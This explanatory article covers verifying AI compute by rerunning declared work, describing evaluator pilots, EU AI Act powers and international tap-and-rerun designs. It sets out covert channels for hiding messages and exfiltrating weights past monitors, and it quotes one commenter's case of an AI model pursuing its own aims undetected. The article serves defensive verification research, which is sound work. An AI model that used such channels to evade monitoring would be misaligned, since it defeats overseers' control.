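- Transluce reviews the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
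- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

None of these assessments at either company has the stated aim of replaying training or confirming which model produced an answer. Transluce's is the most relevant to the claim about evaluations, but it concerns how well the tests capture bad behaviour rather than whether rerunning them gives the reported result.

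OpenAI gives assessors some of the material that a recomputation check needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research also gets computing power for its own tests and records of interventions in training, and METR can sample checkpoints and rollouts from the reinforcement learning run. A bit-exact replay would also need the optimizer state, the random seeds, and kernels that give repeatable results. The assessor would have to choose which training segments to replay itself, after the developer had committed to the records, whereas OpenAI offers Apollo Research "selected" checkpoints.

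Recomputation could also help assessors publish what they learn. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Rerunning an evaluation would be one way to establish such a fact. Rerunning evaluations and sampled answers would also be a realistic start, because it takes a few GPUs for a day or so rather than thousands for more than a week.

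The European Commission has powers that don't depend on a company's consent. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers to document their training process, data and compute. The Commission can demand these documents. If they are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

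The Act doesn't mention recomputation, but its wording on technical access may be broad enough to let the Commission rerun an evaluation or a sample of answers. Replaying training is more doubtful. The Act doesn't require developers to keep every checkpoint, log their random seeds or use deterministic kernels, so a developer could meet every documentation requirement and still be unable to reproduce a training step.

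## Recomputation in an international agreement

A government can't order a rival state to open its records the way a regulator can order a company to. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how they develop and use AI. Each would be the prover for its own data centers and the verifier for the other's. Both would want to keep their models secret, and neither would trust chips that the other had made or could have altered.

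In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) plans for a worst case in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to break the agreement unnoticed, and the verifier is a government hoping to steal weights, code and data through the inspections. The agreement might permit only approved models and ban uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. Using an approved model for a banned purpose would be the hardest violation to detect. Totals such as the number of training operations would not reveal it, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

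The distrust of chips is well founded. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

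### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should log occasional snapshots of a model's weights. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, and inspectors would replay parts of the run to check whether it led to the logged snapshots. The log would tie the transcript to real hardware, but the verifier would have to trust the chip that wrote the log.

Later proposals put more of the monitoring outside the chip. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explored how separate network equipment could limit the bandwidth between machines so that a cluster can do only certain kinds of work. This needs no recomputation, but it distinguishes only between broad classes of work, such as training and inference.

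Two reports from July 2025 gave recomputation a more specific role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the required properties, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. Recomputation directly serves only the first. Baker and colleagues would combine it with power meters and other sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

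They also warn that false records can pass a replay. A "training" program could overwrite the weights with values computed elsewhere and hidden in the data, and a rerun would reproduce them exactly, so the verifier also has to inspect the code. A prover could also join the records of two different runs. Only the step at the join would be false, so a random sample would probably miss it, and the verifier would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

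Baker and colleagues ask only that a rerun of training reproduce the results approximately. They judge exact replication feasible for inference, because each of the six obstacles they identify has a fairly simple remedy.

| Obstacle to exact inference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Record the seeds |
| Routing to experts that depends on other requests in the batch | Rerun the whole batch |
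| Varying order of addition | Use integers, or infrastructure that fixes the order |
| Overflow that stops at the largest number | Let the number wrap around instead |
| Different rounding rules | Agree on one rule for the few functions that divide |
| Hardware errors | Repeat computations that disagree |

Even with integers, overflow can make a result depend on the order of operations. In a format that runs from −128 to 127 and caps results at those limits, (127 + 50) − 50 gives 77 because the first sum is capped at 127, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. If results wrap around instead, both give 127.

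Baker and colleagues considered integer arithmetic the simplest way to deal with rounding. Cankaya's later tests of ordinary floating-point inference suggest, however, that a prover would not have to convert its models to integers.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that states support such checks by installing simple verification devices in their data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have verified, which could compute on secret data without revealing it. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which the rules may also have to cover. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computation today but could do so after five years of serious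 effort.

A jointly verified data center requires both sides to trust the same machines. Cankaya considers such trust unrealistic for complex chips and proposes that each side bring its own computer to the check.

### Recording what enters and leaves

In Cankaya's design, a group of a few hundred GPUs has no connection to the outside except through monitored cables. A request to a model goes through five steps:

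1. The request enters and the answer leaves through a network tap, a device that copies everything on the line, including file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the data in groups of packets. It can't interpret the content, and nobody can reprogram it.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A passive splitter, in which the glass cores of two fibres touch, gives the prover an identical copy.
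4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. This confirms that the verifier's tap sends out hashes and nothing else.
5. The prover stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and keeps a list that states which hashes belong to which request or file.

The light carrying the hashes could still leak secrets through its exact timing or colour. The prover therefore passes the hashes through its own relay, which converts the light into electrical signals and back into new light, and sends them on its own schedule. The verifier's device receives a copy of the relay's output, so it can check that the prover did not alter the hashes. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Each side records each hash's arrival time itself.

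The taps are meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster, not to stop the work itself. This works well against a hidden training run that produces terabytes of weights, but less well against a hidden computation that answers a yes-or-no question. Cankaya suggests an optional second check, in which the verifier fills the cluster's memory with random data, leaving no room for undeclared models, and asks for samples at short notice. A server reads its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but takes one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a slow answer can reveal that the data was elsewhere.

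### Rerunning the sample

The verifier can pick hashes at any later time. The rerun takes place inside the prover's facility, in a sealed room that might hold as few as three server racks. The room contains at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the third.

1. The verifier sends in its selection through a one-way link.
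2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the weights and the recorded conditions of the computation.
3. Each set of computers hashes the traffic, compares the result with the selected hashes and rebuilds the request and the answer.
4. Each set reruns the declared work and compares the output with the recorded one.
5. Each set checks whether the work complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on the approved list.
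6. If all sets reach the same verdict, the result leaves the room through a relay like the one for the taps, and both sides see it.

If nothing is wrong, the result could be only the hashes that passed. If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate. If the computers' results don't match one another, nothing leaves the room, and the mismatch also calls for an investigation. Even this mismatch reveals one bit of information, so a malicious verifier could make its computers fail on purpose to leak secrets slowly. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such failures they will tolerate.

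If the verifier has no fast AI chips that it trusts, it can use a simple trusted computer to supervise an untrusted GPU. The trusted computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so that a rigged GPU can't copy it. The trusted computer then compares the GPU's output with the claimed one. Because the prover supplies the inputs, the verifier would also have to make sure that the claimed output isn't hidden in them.

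### Why the taps need exact reruns

A tolerance check leaves the prover some room to hide messages in its answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the room that remains after a good statistical check at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second,

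enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. Exact reruns would close most of this channel. By comparison, a prover that hid messages in the timing of faked hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits per day.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (ICML 2026) accepts inexact reruns and measures how much information from undeclared work they could miss. The prover must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less such information the output can contain. The estimate of 40 million bits per second shows why even a small unexplained remainder matters for a large cluster.

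### The tap design and its simulation

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the tap in the most detail, but the tap's developers have only simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much.

Besides hashing, the device has to remove hidden messages from the parts of network traffic that no rerun can check. For example, the sender can freely choose each connection's port number. A sender that picks 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" sends one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The device replaces such numbers with random ones. Neither side may choose these alone, so each commits to a random number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly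 and releases them on a fixed schedule.

Each hash must cover enough text that the verifier can't guess the content. A hash of a single token has only about 200,000 possible inputs, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a computer can try them all quickly. The design's recommended minimum is ten tokens per hash.

Storage would be affordable. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends each token in its own 200-byte message, a year of output takes up 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The prover could shrink the records considerably by packing several tokens into each message. The speed also looks achievable, since existing programmable chips that cost about $4,000 could hash 410 billion bits per second with an eighth of their circuits. These are calculations from the specifications of existing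 parts, so they don't show that the complete device would work or resist attack.

### When sampling deters

Sampling relies on a covert adversary's fear of exposure. If q is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain, cheating does not pay as long as

q · C > G.

If the verifier checks n random records and finds no fault, it can be 95 percent confident that the false share is below the p for which

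(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

A sample of 3,000 requests with no violations rules out a violation rate above 0.1 percent. But the 200,000-GPU fleet in Cankaya's example answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 percent of those would be 17 million violations a day. The verifier has to decide whether violations on that scale would matter.

A prover that keeps cheating is more likely to be caught over time. If 0.01 percent of records are false, the verifier will probably miss them with a single sample of 3,000, but has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with ten daily samples of that size. The verifier can also recheck the old hashes, which remain available, with better software, so the prover has to guess what that software will detect.

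This reasoning does not apply to a single decisive violation. The chance that 3,000 draws include one particular request out of 17 billion is about one in 5.7 million, so the penalty for getting caught would have to be about 5.7 million times the gain to deter the violation. One answer containing a weapon design might be decisive, though training a forbidden model takes far more computation and leaves more traces.

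Deterrence also fails if C is small, as it is for a state that has already decided to leave the agreement. Such a state has little to lose from exposure and may need to stay hidden for only a few weeks. The checks might still give the other side some warning, but Cankaya notes that warning helps only if the consequences follow in time.

The calculation also assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the prover, but states can rehearse attacks in secret on copies of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. A flaw in the taps could hide every violation, however large the sample, so the design relies on several kinds of monitoring.

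In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, one commenter raised the case of an honest prover whose AI model pursues its own aims. The model could act through permitted channels, and its traffic would still hash and replay correctly. The threat of punishment is aimed at governments and may not influence the model.

### The burden of determinism

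Another commenter objected that exact replay is too demanding. The AI framework, mathematical libraries, GPU communication, compiler and every custom kernel all have to repeat exactly, and any update can break this. The burden would be the same for honest and forbidden work, so developers would have a reason to move serious work to machines outside the scheme.

Cankaya replied that inference already gives the same results under fixed conditions and that developers want this for their own purposes. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Each training step depends on the one before, and the critic thought that samples of training could not be checked with little compute.

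A verifier can replay a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint. The difficulty is scale, since no outsider has replayed a training run as large as DeepSeek-V4's. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

The taps add a source of variation unrelated to GPUs. An operating system doesn't always divide the same data into the same network packets, and different packets give different hashes. The prover can store the traffic as it was sent or use special network software that always forms the same packets. Cankaya mentions forthcoming research that achieved this between several machines.

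### Telling an accident from a violation

A mismatch can come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, and it will deter nobody if the verifier excuses them all. Cankaya cites the mistaken certainty that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

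Silent hardware faults should rarely cause mismatches in exact reruns of inference. At the rate Meta reported, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would have one or two such faults a day. If each fault corrupted the results of a few dozen of that day's 17 billion requests, a sample of 3,000 requests would almost never include an affected one. Several mismatches in one sample would therefore point to a more widespread cause, such as a defective machine, an unrecorded setting or a false declaration.

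The larger problem is judging what the work was for. The verifier can't check that by comparing hashes, so Cankaya expects AI programs to read the sampled requests and look for banned uses. If such a program wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, then 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms daily, or more than 1,000 a year. Commenters pointed out that a cheater could hide among these false alarms and let the verifier get used to ignoring them. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigating alarms largely open, which makes it the least developed part of the proposal.

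Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity:

- The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
- It checks the suspicious facility or activity more intensively.
- The prover lets the tests reveal more information, or lets people inspect material that normally only programs may see.
- In extreme cases, the prover switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

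The states could also impose partial penalties, so that a prover can't combine many ambiguous incidents into one large violation. Such steps can also harm honest provers. The false alarm rate therefore limits how strict an agreement can be, and the states would have to measure it before they relied on the system.

### Training in several places

The design works best if a whole computation stays behind a few monitored cables. When a training run spans several data centers, the GPUs exchange gradients over long distances. This traffic is too large to record in full, and some of it could be diverted to machines outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues calculate that even within a data center, a single tap near the GPUs could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

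One commenter suggested monitoring every participating data center and requiring hashes of the data leaving one to match hashes of the data entering another. Cankaya proposes taps that record randomly chosen links, so that the prover can't predict when the verifier is watching. He also expects the next generation of very large clusters to make training across data centers unnecessary. Harack and colleagues instead assume that training across many small sites will lose hardly any efficiency. If they are right, an agreement would have to cover far more sites, and the links between them would become a central problem.

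### Undeclared data centers

A government can escape recomputation completely by building a secret data center. Cankaya agrees that this problem comes before the one he addresses, and he considers it more political than technical.

Other methods would have to find such sites. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from factory to destruction, and interviewing people who would know about a hidden site, such as builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. The prover could send employees to regular private meetings in a building the verifier controls, so nobody could tell which of them had reported a violation. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds infrared images of a data center's heat, but notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate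 simulation.

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to work that takes thousands of advanced chips for several months, because smaller projects are much harder to find. If algorithms improve quickly, smaller hidden sites will become more dangerous. A very demanding check on declared data centers could also give states more reason to hide work elsewhere.

### Where governments stand

Governments are still far from using such a system. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. The United States introduced reporting requirements in 2023 and revoked the order behind them in January 2025. The European Commission's newer power to send in its own experts applies to companies, not to rival states. Ansari describes international proposals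 as conceptual or in early negotiation.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, is fairly optimistic about verification. According to the brief, it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, whether it is used for training or inference, where training data came from, and whether the developer complies with safety tests. The methods listed include human audits and software records that are hard to falsify.

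Rivalry between the US and China remains an obstacle to an agreement. Asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries had backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Better verification would address part of this fear. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which new methods of checking missiles helped make possible.

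The technology would also take time to develop and deploy. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most important for a treaty were the least mature. Meters built into AI chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Cankaya wants to avoid this wait by adding devices to existing data centers within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent.

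### What engineers have already tested

Several parts of the design already exist in other fields, although mostly for less demanding purposes.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Germany's stock exchange uses 60 devices to record trading traffic | A tap that withstands attacks by a government |
| Removal of hidden messages | Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to do this at high speed | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
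| Secure room for reruns | Nuclear inspectors have systems that analyse secret warhead data and show only a yes or no | A system that can rerun large AI models |
| Agreement between separate computers | Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use it to guard against faults | Tests against deliberate sabotage |
| Memory checks | The engineering company Amodo Design has run first experiments | A test that can tell one server's memory from another's |
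| AI inspectors | A program based on Claude distinguished training from inference using readings such as power and temperature | Evidence that it resists deliberate deception |

The nuclear systems are the closest precedent for the secure room, but their task is much simpler. They analyse a radiation measurement with simple hardware that both sides can inspect, while rerunning a language model requires complex chips and a lot of software. Cankaya's emulator can replace the GPU for some models, but so far it is slow and doesn't cover training.

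Cankaya asked that *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a plain-language account of the system, stress that the system is a proposal and that many of its parts still need extensive work. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a first demonstration with one inference server, one tap and one verification server would represent the larger system fairly well, and a small team of engineers could develop the tap in a few months.
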